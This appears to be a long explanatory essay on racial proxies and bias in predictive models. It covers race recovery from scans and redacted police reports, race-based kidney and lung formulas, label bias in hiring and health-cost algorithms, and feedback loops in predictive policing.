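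Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, trained standard image-recognition models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans, which radiologists can't do. On chest X-rays, the AUC for Black patients was between 0.95 and 0.99, and it was still at least 0.96 on images from other hospitals. The AUC was 0.80 to 0.90 for CT scans from other hospitals and 0.82 to 0.84 for mammograms.

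Banerjee and colleagues concluded that the models were not relying on obvious differences in bodies, illness or imaging to identify race. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55 at best, and the patients' recorded diseases gave 0.61 at best. Removing bone density information from the X-rays left the models' AUC at 0.94 or higher.

Later work has put more weight on how hospitals take the images. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe one study that predicted race from only the mix of gray levels in an X-ray, and another that found that the patient's position relative to the machine was a major contributor. *RadDiff* (2026), which presents a system for describing in words how two sets of scans differ, also attributes race prediction largely to causes other than biology. If that is right, X-rays, like addresses,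 reveal race partly through the circumstances in which people live or receive care.

Models can also infer race from written notes. Cheng and colleagues describe a 2022 study of patients in Boston and New York in which models distinguished Black from white patients with an AUC of up to 0.83, using only clinical notes. More than 40 physicians couldn't tell the patients' race from the same notes. But medical data don't always reveal race. In another study Cheng and colleagues describe, models identified patients' age and sex from heart ultrasounds but could not reliably identify their race.

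The most direct recent test of deletion uses police reports. A California law requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from a version of the report with race, names and skin color redacted. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested how well someone could still guess the arrested person's race after redaction by a program they had built. Prosecutors used the program in at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

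Walia and colleagues had a language model read 1,445 reports and rate many kinds of detail, including names, neighborhoods, clothing, vehicles and ways of speaking, for signs that the arrested person was not white. A simpler statistical model then predicted the recorded race from these ratings. To imitate a perfect redaction, the researchers dropped the ratings for the details it would have removed.

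| Information that remains | AUC within a county |
|---|---|
| The full report | 0.82 |
| The report without race, names or skin color, as the law requires | 0.70 |
| The same, also without locations, hairstyle, hair color or eye color | 0.63 |
| Only county demographics, the alleged offense and basic features of the text | 0.53 |

Deleting the obvious information left well over half of the full report's advantage over guessing. Deleting locations as well made a clear difference, but some of the signal remained in details a prosecutor may need, such as a victim's exact words. The remaining signal could be smaller than these figures suggest, because the language model rated complete reports, so a name it had read in one sentence may have affected its rating of the clothes in another. No one has yet measured how well prosecutors guess race from the redacted reports.

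### Recoverable race and used race

Across these studies, race is usually easy to recover from a name combined with a detailed address, and often from scans, free text or a full set of financial details. It is harder to recover from a few measurements that differ little between groups, or from many that mostly repeat one another.

But a model trained to predict something else may not use the race it could recover. Banerjee and colleagues froze a model that they had trained only to detect disease, then replaced its last layer with a new one trained to predict race from the frozen part's outputs. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.86. This shows that the disease model had retained information about race, so it may have learned to use race in diagnosis.

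*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), by Ben Glocker and colleagues, examined whether disease models rely on race, using X-rays from about 86,000 patients. According to Sutariya and Petersen's summary, the disease models carried about as much information about race as a network trained on ordinary photographs. That network was never trained to diagnose disease, so it can't have learned race as a diagnostic shortcut. Finding race information in a disease model is therefore poor evidence that the model relies on it. Sutariya and Petersen also report that much of the apparent underdiagnosis of Black patients tended to disappear after adjusting for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

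Sutariya and Petersen repeated the frozen-model test and found much less information about race, with an AUC of 0.64 at the hospital that supplied the training images and 0.62 elsewhere. They used only frontal X-rays and one image per patient, among other precautions, and tested four racial and ethnic groups, so the drop from 0.86 can't be attributed to any single change. It does show that how much information about race can be recovered from a model depends on how people build it.

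Deleting explicit mentions of race can also leave a model's errors largely unchanged. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared chest X-ray models whose early training included written reports. The typical racial gap in false alarms was 9.2 percentage points when those reports left out demographic terms and 10.2 points when they named the patient's race, sex and age band. The models may have recovered race from the images, but a gap in false alarms can also arise without this, for example if one group has more of some other condition that raises its scores. The accuracy of the ranking did not differ significantly by race in any of the study's 299 models.

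Richer data can make a protected attribute such as race less useful to a model, as in Fagan's example of the divorced borrowers, but Gillis points out an exception. Age may itself affect a borrower's future income, so a model with richer data could get better at reconstructing the borrower's age.

Better data can make a proxy useless for prediction even though the proxy still reveals the group. In the example of the two zip codes, suppose that 95% of people with savings repay and 75% of people without savings do, whatever their group or address. If 75% of group A and 25% of group B have savings in each zip code, the groups' overall repayment rates are still 90% and 80%. Once the lender records savings, zip code adds nothing to the prediction, and a well-trained model gives it no weight. Anyone with the file could still use zip code to guess an applicant's group correctly 80% of the time.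 With the same 85% cutoff, the lender now approves 75% of group A and 25% of group B. The gap in approvals has fallen only from 60 points to 50, but an applicant from group B who has savings gets the loan in either zip code.

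## What goes wrong when a group average stands in for a person?

If a lender knows only applicants' group and zip code, it must give two applicants who share both the same prediction, the average for people like them. It could distinguish between them if it also recorded their savings. The shared prediction is a group profile, which is the average or typical pattern of a group applied to each of its members. A group profile can be correct as an average and still predict poorly for either applicant.

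### Half a standard deviation

Suppose two groups of equal size differ in average job performance by half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely values spread around an average. The spread is the same within each group, and performance follows a bell curve. If one standard deviation counts as one point, each group's average lies 0.25 points from the overall average. The difference between the groups then contributes 0.25² = 0.0625 to the total variance, while differences among members of the same group contribute 1. Group membership explains

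$$\frac{0.0625}{1 + 0.0625} \approx 0.059$$

or about 6% of the variation. Someone who predicts each worker's performance from the group average, instead of the overall average, makes errors that are typically only 3% smaller.

An employer might still think it safer to hire from the higher-performing group. If one candidate comes at random from each group, the gap between them averages 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The chance that the candidate from the lower group is the better worker is

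$$\Phi\left(\frac{-0.5}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.36$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. An employer who always chose by group would pick the worse candidate about 36% of the time.

The same difference looks larger among top performers. About 2.3% of the lower group perform more than two points above that group's average, while 6.7% of the higher group pass the same mark. Anyone who saw only these people would meet nearly three from the higher group for each one from the lower. But 93% of the higher group aren't top performers, so group membership is still a bad way to find a top performer.

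Employers usually have some evidence about each candidate, such as a test score. Suppose the score $X$ equals true ability plus random error, and $r$ is the share of the variance in scores within a group that comes from ability. The estimate of a candidate's ability with the smallest average squared error is

$$\hat{T} = rX + (1 - r)\mu_g$$

where $\mu_g$ is the average of the candidate's group. If $r$ is 0.5, two candidates with identical scores from groups half a point apart get estimates a quarter of a point apart. If $r$ is 0.9, the difference falls to 0.05, and with a perfect test it disappears, just as zip code became useless once the lender recorded savings. With a poor test, using the group average does reduce the average error. It does this by marking down everyone in the lower group, including the candidates who earned their scores.

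### Averages that mix different people

A broad category can also hide a group whose circumstances are very different from the average. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit research organization, gives the example of Hmong communities in the United States. They face severe disadvantage, but institutions that classify them as "Asian American and Pacific Islander" tend to assume they have the opportunities typical of that category.

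Averages are especially likely to hide small groups. If 95% of a category has a poverty rate of 8% and the other 5% has a rate of 40%, the category's rate is 9.6%. A scholarship fund that looks for categories with more than 15% poverty would miss the smaller group. A model would make the same mistake if its only relevant feature were the broad category. Collecting more records wouldn't help, because the model would only estimate the 9.6% more precisely.

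### How a kidney formula came to use race

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. A rate below 60 usually means chronic kidney disease. Measuring GFR directly requires giving the patient a marker substance and tracking how fast the body clears it, so laboratories estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle and builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

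In 2009 a research group, the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), published a formula that became standard:

$$\text{eGFR} = 141 \times \min\left(\frac{S}{\kappa}, 1\right)^{\alpha} \times \max\left(\frac{S}{\kappa}, 1\right)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{\text{age}} \times 1.018\,[\text{if female}] \times 1.159\,[\text{if Black}]$$

Here $S$ is the creatinine level, $\kappa$ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and $\alpha$ is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. A 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.7 milligrams per deciliter gets an estimate of about 18 if he is not Black.

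The researchers included race because Black participants in earlier studies had higher average creatinine than other participants with the same measured GFR. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* traces the adjustment to a conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle. If the difference was real, a formula without race would make Black patients' kidneys look worse than they were. Doctors might then give them too little of a drug or withhold a useful scan. An older formula used a larger factor, 1.212.

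The group used race as a stand-in for muscle, but could not test that link directly because its data on muscle were incomplete. It pooled data on 8,254 people from ten studies, and the Black and non-Black participants differed in more than race. Of the non-Black participants, 17% were prospective kidney donors and 37% had diabetes, compared with 3% and 11% of the Black participants. Adding diabetes and weight to the formula barely improved it, so these differences may not explain the race factor of 1.159, but they make it hard to treat that number as a fact about Black people in general.

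For patients with failing kidneys, the factor could delay a transplant. American patients who aren't yet on dialysis start earning waiting time when their estimate falls to 20 or below. For a Black patient, the factor raised an estimate of 18 to 20.9 (18 × 1.159), so the patient earned none. The unadjusted estimate had to fall to 17.3 before the adjusted one reached 20. For someone losing 1.5 points a year, the drop from 20 to 17.3 would add 22 months to the wait.

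The factor also seems to have been inaccurate for these patients. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* examined Black participants with a measured GFR between 15 and 45. On average, the formula overestimated their GFR by 3.1 points with the factor and underestimated it by 1.7 points without the factor.

"Black" and "non-Black" are also very broad categories. A patient with one Black parent and one white parent got a different estimate depending on which box someone ticked. *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population* cites early evidence that the 2009 formula considerably overestimated GFR in Indians, whom it counted as non-Black. In Europe, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found that estimates without race were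 8.9 points lower for African Surinamese participants than for participants of non-African descent, and 10.4 points lower for Ghanaians. These comparisons don't show either group's true GFR, but they are a reason to doubt that one multiplier suits both.

### What happened when the factor went

In July 2020 two American kidney organizations set up a task force on the use of race in estimating kidney function. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, it recommended that every US laboratory immediately adopt a new formula, which CKD-EPI had produced by refitting its old data without race. Some hospitals had already simply deleted the race factor from the 2009 formula, which gave Black patients the values meant for everyone else.

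CKD-EPI compared the options on 4,050 people with directly measured GFR, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median error of each estimate.

| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, creatinine without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C without race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |
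| 2012, cystatin C alone, without race | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low |

The 2021 creatinine formula still relies on a group average, now taken across everyone in the old data. About a third of those people were Black, so the formula gives estimates that are too low for Black patients and too high for others. The errors for Black patients are about as large as before, but in the opposite direction. The gap between the two groups' errors more than doubled, from 3.2 points to 7.6.

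The two studies concern different patients, which may explain why this appears to conflict with the finding that dropping the factor made estimates more accurate for Black patients with poor kidney function. The Black participants in CKD-EPI's comparison had an average GFR of 84, far above the level at which anyone considers a transplant, and a formula that is more accurate at a GFR of 20 can be less accurate at 84.

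The direction of an error matters as much as its size. An estimate that is too low can lead to an earlier diagnosis, but it can also lead a doctor to withhold a drug that is unsafe for failing kidneys. CKD-EPI projected that the new creatinine formula would raise the share of Black adults with chronic kidney disease from 14.3% to 16.3%, or about 600,000 more people. Among other adults, the share would fall from 11.7% to 10.3%, or about 3 million fewer. Some of those 3 million presumably do have kidney disease, and their doctors would now notice it later.

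Using cystatin C, a protein whose level depends much less on muscle, largely avoids this choice. Estimates from cystatin C alone had median errors below one point in both groups. The 2021 formula that combines it with creatinine came within 30% of the measured value for 90% to 91% of patients in both groups, compared with about 87% for the 2021 creatinine-only formula. But few laboratories routinely measured cystatin C in 2021.

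Practice still varies. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, reports that Europe's federation of clinical laboratories continues to support the 2009 formula without a separate value for Black patients. That option was the least accurate for Black patients in CKD-EPI's comparison. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organizations were still urging American clinicians to switch to race-free estimates for medication decisions.

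### Giving back the waiting time

The national transplant network banned race-based estimates in July 2022. In January 2023 it began requiring hospitals to look for Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed. A candidate qualifies if an old test gave an estimate above 20 with the race factor but would have given 20 or less without it. The candidate's waiting time then starts from the date of that test, according to SRTR, the national transplant registry.

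By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a median of 1.7 extra years. That is a large gain, since the average wait is three to five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied 181,314 candidates to see whether this led to more transplants (HealthDay, 2026). They estimated the trend before the policy began in January 2023 and looked for a jump at that point. The rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and by 0.6 among everyone else, though the smaller rise could easily be chance.

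Other candidates' results make it less likely that a general change in transplantation caused the jump, but a change that affected only Black candidates could still explain it. Donated kidneys are scarce, so moving some people up the list should move others down. The study found no sign of this, but any loss might be hard to detect because it would be spread over more than twice as many people.

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital, of whom only 109 had received extra time by April 2024. Another 104 lacked the laboratory records to prove their case, and nine had died. A remedy that depends on old blood tests will miss people who saw a doctor too rarely to have any.

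### Lung tests

Race adjustments in lung tests raise a similar problem. The patient blows into a machine, and software compares the volume of air with the volume predicted for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older formulas predicted lower volumes for Black patients, so the same result could count as impaired in a white patient and normal in a Black one. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists these tests, along with kidney estimates and childbirth calculators, among tools whose race adjustments have often disadvantaged Black patients.

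In 2024, James Diao and colleagues estimated the effects of switching to a single lung-function formula for all races in the United States. Findings of impairment in which the lungs hold less air than expected would rise 141% among Black people and fall 69% among white people. Disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion a year for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans. The old and new formulas predicted symptoms and deaths about equally well, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer either.

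Not every Black patient would gain from the switch. A lower reading can help with a disability claim, but it can also disqualify someone from a physically demanding job or make a surgeon reluctant to remove a lung tumor.

### When race corrects for bad records

Critics of the kidney factor argued that it delayed care for Black patients. Leaving race out of other models can also delay their care. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines a model that predicts colorectal cancer partly from whether a patient reports a parent or sibling with the disease. Earlier research had found that white patients know more about their relatives' cancers than Black patients do, and that doctors record more of what white patients know. A record with no family history is therefore weaker evidence of low risk for a Black patient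 than for a white one.

The data covered 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, most of whom had joined the study through community health centers in twelve southern states. Among Black participants, 5.9% reported a family history of the cancer and 7.2% didn't know. Among white participants, the figures were 8.4% and 4.4%. Yet Black participants were slightly more likely to develop the cancer within ten years, at 1.5% compared with 1.3%.

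Zink and colleagues then built two models from the same features, which included age, sex, weight, smoking and past screening. One left out race, while the other included it and let family history count differently for Black and white participants. The table gives the odds of cancer in each model relative to those of a white participant with no reported family history, holding the other features fixed.

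| Participant | Model without race | Model with race |
|---|---|---|
| White, no reported history | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| White, reported history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no reported history | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Black, reported history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The model without race used a single weight for family history, which was too low for white participants and too high for Black ones, and it underestimated Black participants' risk overall. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk, less than their share of the whole study. With race included in the model, they made up 74.4%. If doctors offered screening to the riskier half, leaving race out would mean fewer Black patients got it.

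Both models were weak at ranking people, and the second was only slightly better. The AUC rose from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants and hardly changed for white participants. The second model's predicted risks were closer to the actual rates in both groups, which was the more useful improvement.

Missing reports probably explain less of this than the paper suggests. If Black participants had affected relatives as often as white participants reported having them, about 2.5% of Black participants had an affected relative they didn't report. If those people had 1.8 times the usual odds, they would raise the overall odds for Black participants with no reported history by only about 2%, but in the model those odds are 38% higher. So few missing reports also couldn't make a reported history almost worthless as a predictor. Mistaken reports of cancer might contribute, or the true effect for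 Black participants may be larger than the estimated 1.02, since the margin of error runs up to 1.34. Zink and colleagues accept that the higher baseline risk probably also reflects unequal screening and care. Race still improved the predictions when they accounted for income, education and insurance.

Their argument applies to any feature that hospitals record less reliably for one group. In the formula for the job candidates, $r$ would be smaller for that group, so the best prediction would give the recorded feature less weight and the group average more. This adjustment can't repair a model trained on a biased label, such as health costs used as a measure of illness.

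Medicine has mostly kept moving away from using race in clinical tools. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions that have abandoned race-based tools. This trend doesn't resolve the problem Zink and colleagues raised. The kidney factor made Black patients look healthier than other patients with the same blood test result, while the cancer model made them look sicker and so more likely to be offered a test. A hospital that removes race from both will help some Black patients and harm others.

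### Is it wrong to judge people by their group?

Many people would object to an employer who hires by group even if the group averages were accurate. A candidate from the group with the lower average can be the better worker and still lose the job because of how other people perform. People commonly call this a failure to treat someone as an individual.

The usual reply is that all prediction relies on generalization. The loan applicant's score of 0.12 is only the default rate among people like her. Even interviewers judge a candidate by comparison with people they have met before. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer defended generalization on these grounds. No lender, doctor or employer can treat people as individuals if that means never judging them by the record of others.

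That reply defeats the broadest form of the objection, but not several narrower ones. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that treating people as individuals means giving proper weight to evidence of how they have used their freedom to choose. On this view, a lender may generalize from an applicant's card balance, which partly reflects her decisions, but wrongs her if it lets her race override that evidence. The distinction is blurred, because her balance also depends on whether her parents could help with the rent. It is also of little use in medicine, because patients don't choose their creatinine levels.

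Another objection is that the harm repeats. A person who loses one job because an employer dislikes left-handed applicants can apply elsewhere. But if lenders, landlords, insurers and employers all use race, or features that reveal it, the same people are held back by their group's average each time. Relying on the average may also help make it true. When an employer marks down everyone from a group regardless of effort, people in that group have less to gain from training, so fewer may train.

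This seems to me the strongest reason to treat race differently from most features, because it holds even when the average is accurate and the employer isn't hostile.

The remaining objection is that an institution that uses race may not have made enough effort to learn about the person. Laboratories could have measured cystatin C, and a lender can ask about savings. When better evidence is available at a reasonable cost, an institution that uses race instead saves money at the expense of people who are atypical of their group. The objection is much weaker when no better evidence exists, as may be true of an unknown family history.

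### What a race column measures

Race appeared in the kidney formula as if it were a property of the patient's body, like age. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) reject this reading in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that being Black in the United States also means "being on the receiving end of generations of oppression and disenfranchisement". On this view, a race column is a rough record of how institutions have treated people, including where they let families live and whether they lent them money.

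The race coefficient of 1.38 in the cancer model would then measure the effects of missed screening, poor access to doctors and other conditions that Black participants met more often, rather than a biological difference. It should shrink if those conditions improve, and it should differ between countries. A hospital that treated it as permanent might stop looking for the causes, and would keep overestimating Black patients' risk after those causes had gone. Partnership on AI describes this mistake as studying race instead of racism.

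Race is a poor measure of a person's exposure to discrimination. A dataset's race column holds the same value for a doctor who arrived from Ghana last year and for a woman whose grandparents could not get an insured mortgage in Baltimore. The value may also depend on who records it, because people may describe their own race differently from how a landlord or police officer perceives it, and the landlord acts on his perception. Airbnb therefore used the race that other people perceived when it studied whether hosts were rejecting guests because of race.

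Race can carry biological information, because American racial categories partly follow ancestry. But when a known gene matters, as in sickle-cell anemia, a test for that gene is a better guide than a person's racial category.

A prediction can be accurate even when the pattern behind it has a structural cause. If exclusion from housing left Black families with less wealth, a race coefficient in a model of loan defaults could be statistically correct because of that exclusion. A clinic that learns a patient has had poor access to care can offer a colonoscopy, but a lender that learns an applicant's family was shut out of homeownership usually charges her more or refuses the loan, which penalizes her for what earlier lenders did.

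## How do past decisions enter the outcomes a model learns to predict?

The problems so far have mostly come from features, such as a zip code that reveals race or a race column used as a proxy for muscle mass. Past discrimination can also enter a model through its label, the outcome it learns to predict. Deleting features is a poor remedy for this, because the model still learns to predict the same label from the features that remain.

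Past decisions enter the label, the outcome a model learns to predict, in three ways. An employer may use its own earlier hiring decisions as the label, along with the prejudice in them. A hospital may use spending to measure illness, or a police department may use arrests to measure crime, and both measures are inaccurate. Or the label may be accurate but record an outcome with unjust causes, as when families whom lenders once shut out of homeownership default more often. A better label can help in the first two cases, but not in the third, where the label is already accurate.

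### When the label is an earlier decision

Managers' preferences → who got hired → the label → a model that favors similar applicants

The best-known example is a résumé screener that Amazon began building in 2014 and had abandoned by early 2017. Reuters reported in 2018 that the models rated applicants from one to five stars and that Amazon trained them on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon made the models ignore those terms but couldn't be sure they wouldn't penalize others. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Outsiders never saw the data or learned exactly what the label was, so they can't measure how much past decisions affected the ratings.

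Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, had much better access to another system, made by the vendor pymetrics. Job applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees play from how random people in its database play. The label therefore records roughly whether someone already works for the employer, which influences the model mainly by choosing which employees to include.

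A label like this can carry a workforce's history into the model. Suppose 60% of group A and 50% of group B play one game cautiously, and caution has nothing to do with the job. If group A makes up half of the database but 90% of the employees, then 55% of the people in the database play cautiously, compared with 59% of the employees. The model will give caution a positive weight, so members of group A will tend to score higher.

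Bommasani and colleagues analyzed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The models that screened these applications declined to recommend 42% of them, and an employer is unlikely to consider those any further. Federal guidelines treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above the four-fifths threshold.

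However, the guidelines apply to each job separately, and when jobs are combined, high rates at one can offset low rates at another. The table shows Bommasani and colleagues' results for each position, counting only gaps that were also statistically significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positions that failed the four-fifths test | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
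| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most-selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These disparities arose even though the games contain no names, schools or addresses and pymetrics tries to remove such gaps from every model. Only about 40% of applicants gave their race, so the real number of affected applications is probably higher.

The study doesn't show that the label caused the gaps. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't examine how pymetrics developed each model, and they had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job. Groups may also play the games differently for reasons unrelated to who already works at a company.

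The models also tended to reject the same people. Among applicants who tried for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in data from an earlier experiment with 108 large companies. In *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, Swisher describes a lawsuit over Workday's screening software in which the plaintiff, who applied for more than a hundred jobs, also complains of repeated rejection.

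Whether a model copies an employer's prejudice can depend on the outcome it is trained to predict. Suppose a manager hires men who score at least 60 on a useful test and women who score at least 70. A model trained to predict who got hired will copy the double standard. But a model trained to predict how well employees later performed, without their test scores, will favor women, because the women who were hired did better on average. If the same manager wrote the performance reviews, the prejudice could still enter the model through them.

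### When the label measures the wrong thing

Barriers to care → less spending on equally sick Black patients → the label → lower risk scores → less extra care

Many American hospitals and insurers run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. They use commercial software to choose the patients, and the industry estimates that it applies such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studies one widely used tool, using its features, label and scores for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital.

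The tool used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

Spending was a reasonable label because one aim of the program was to save money, insurers already had exact figures, and sicker patients usually cost more. It was also the industry standard. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading tools, it judged them by how well they predicted costs.

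Judged by cost, the tool treated Black and white patients almost equally. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

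The two findings fit together because hospitals and insurers spent less on equally sick Black patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of them had insurance, so lack of coverage can't be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the causes may include barriers such as transport, work and child care, along with distrust of doctors and how doctors treat Black patients. In a randomized trial they cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted spending accurately had to underestimate how sick Black patients were.

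Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
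| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of spending nearly doubled the Black share of the group it selected. That group accounted for somewhat less of the future spending and more of the future illness, which suits a program for sick people.

The study's best-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The simulation never brought in sicker white patients from below the cutoff, so a tool that ranked everyone by health would produce a smaller change. The 26.7% in the table is a better guide to the effect of a new label.

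Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Among patients with the same scores, it counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in white patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. With the same features, the new label reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

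In 2024 the federal health department extended its nondiscrimination rules to software that supports decisions about patient care, which Swisher describes as a response to this problem. The rule doesn't explicitly cover proxy discrimination. Researchers have also developed ways to detect a bad label before anyone uses it. *AEquity*, a method described in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, compared the same three labels using records from only 1,024 patients. Neither development is evidence that other manufacturers have stopped predicting spending. Algorithms remain widespread in the industry, and an insurer quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* says it uses them in "almost every aspect of our business", including care management.

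### Arrests as a measure of crime

Where police patrol → which crimes they record → the label → where police patrol next

*Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) explains that most tools that claim to predict crime predict arrests instead, because no police department has a full list of crimes. In 2017, American police cleared only 45.6% of the violent offenses and 17.6% of the property offenses in their records by making an arrest.

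Drug use is an exception, because health surveys measure it independently of the police. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland, California, by combining a national survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. The estimates were fairly even across neighborhoods after adjusting for population. They were also similar across racial groups, and slightly higher for white residents, at just over 15%, according to the American Mathematical Society. Yet two mostly nonwhite, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

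Lum and Isaac ran Oakland's police records through the published algorithm of PredPol, then one of the largest vendors of predictive policing software. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. Each day of a simulated year, it flagged the places where it predicted the most crime. Sending police to those places would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and other nonwhite residents at 1.5 times the white rate.

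Critics objected that PredPol didn't sell drug-crime predictions and that people don't always use drugs at home. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Lum replies that drug crime was the case where an independent measure existed. About 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, and research suggests that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. This supports the comparison, but the match isn't exact because dealing may cluster in places where few users live. Such clustering probably explains some of the 200-fold gap, but hardly all of it.

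The bias can also sustain itself. Suppose North and South have equal amounts of crime, but police have recorded 60 crimes in North and 40 in South because they used to patrol North more. The department has ten patrols, and each discovers ten crimes a month wherever it goes. If the department assigns patrols in proportion to the records, six go to North and find 60 crimes, while four go to South and find 40. The totals become 120 and 80, so North still has 60% of the records. More months of data will make the department more confident in that figure but won't move it closer to the true 50%.

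Now suppose it sends eight of the ten patrols to whichever area has more recorded crime.

| | New records, North | New records, South | Total, North | Total, South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Month 1 | 80 | 20 | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| Month 2 | 80 | 20 | 220 | 80 | 73% |
| Month 3 | 80 | 20 | 300 | 100 | 75% |

North's share climbs toward 80%, which is just the share of patrols the department sends there. Lum and Isaac found the same tendency when they added 20% to the recorded crime in each place the algorithm flagged and fed the extra records back into it. The predicted gap between flagged places and the others kept growing.

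*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies mathematically how crime records direct patrols that then add to the records. In its simplest model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, chosen with a probability equal to its share of the records, and adds a record if a crime turns up. If the areas have equal crime rates, the long-run split of visits depends on chance and on the starting records. If a visit to one area finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to the other 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the second.

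"Eventually" can be a very long time. Each area's records grow in proportion to its existing records times its crime rate. If both areas start with 100 records, the typical totals therefore satisfy

$$\frac{n_{11\%}}{100} = \left(\frac{n_{10\%}}{100}\right)^{1.1}$$

and the second area reaches 90% of the records only after more than three trillion recorded crimes. The loop ran much faster in a simulation based on two Oakland areas, where estimated drug use differed by about 30% and 1% of old records expired each day. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all patrols were going to one area, although it had only 56.7% of the pair's estimated drug crime.

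Residents' crime reports weaken the feedback loop because they enter the records even where no officer is present. In Ensign and colleagues' model, the loop persists despite these reports, even under the optimistic assumption that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. Lum and Isaac point out that people who distrust the police may report less crime.

Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting the data by discarding more of the records from heavily patrolled places. A department keeps the record of each crime that a patrol discovers with a probability equal to the share of patrols sent elsewhere. In the first month of the table, it would keep 20% of North's 80 new records and 80% of South's 20. That leaves 16 from each, which correctly indicates equal crime.

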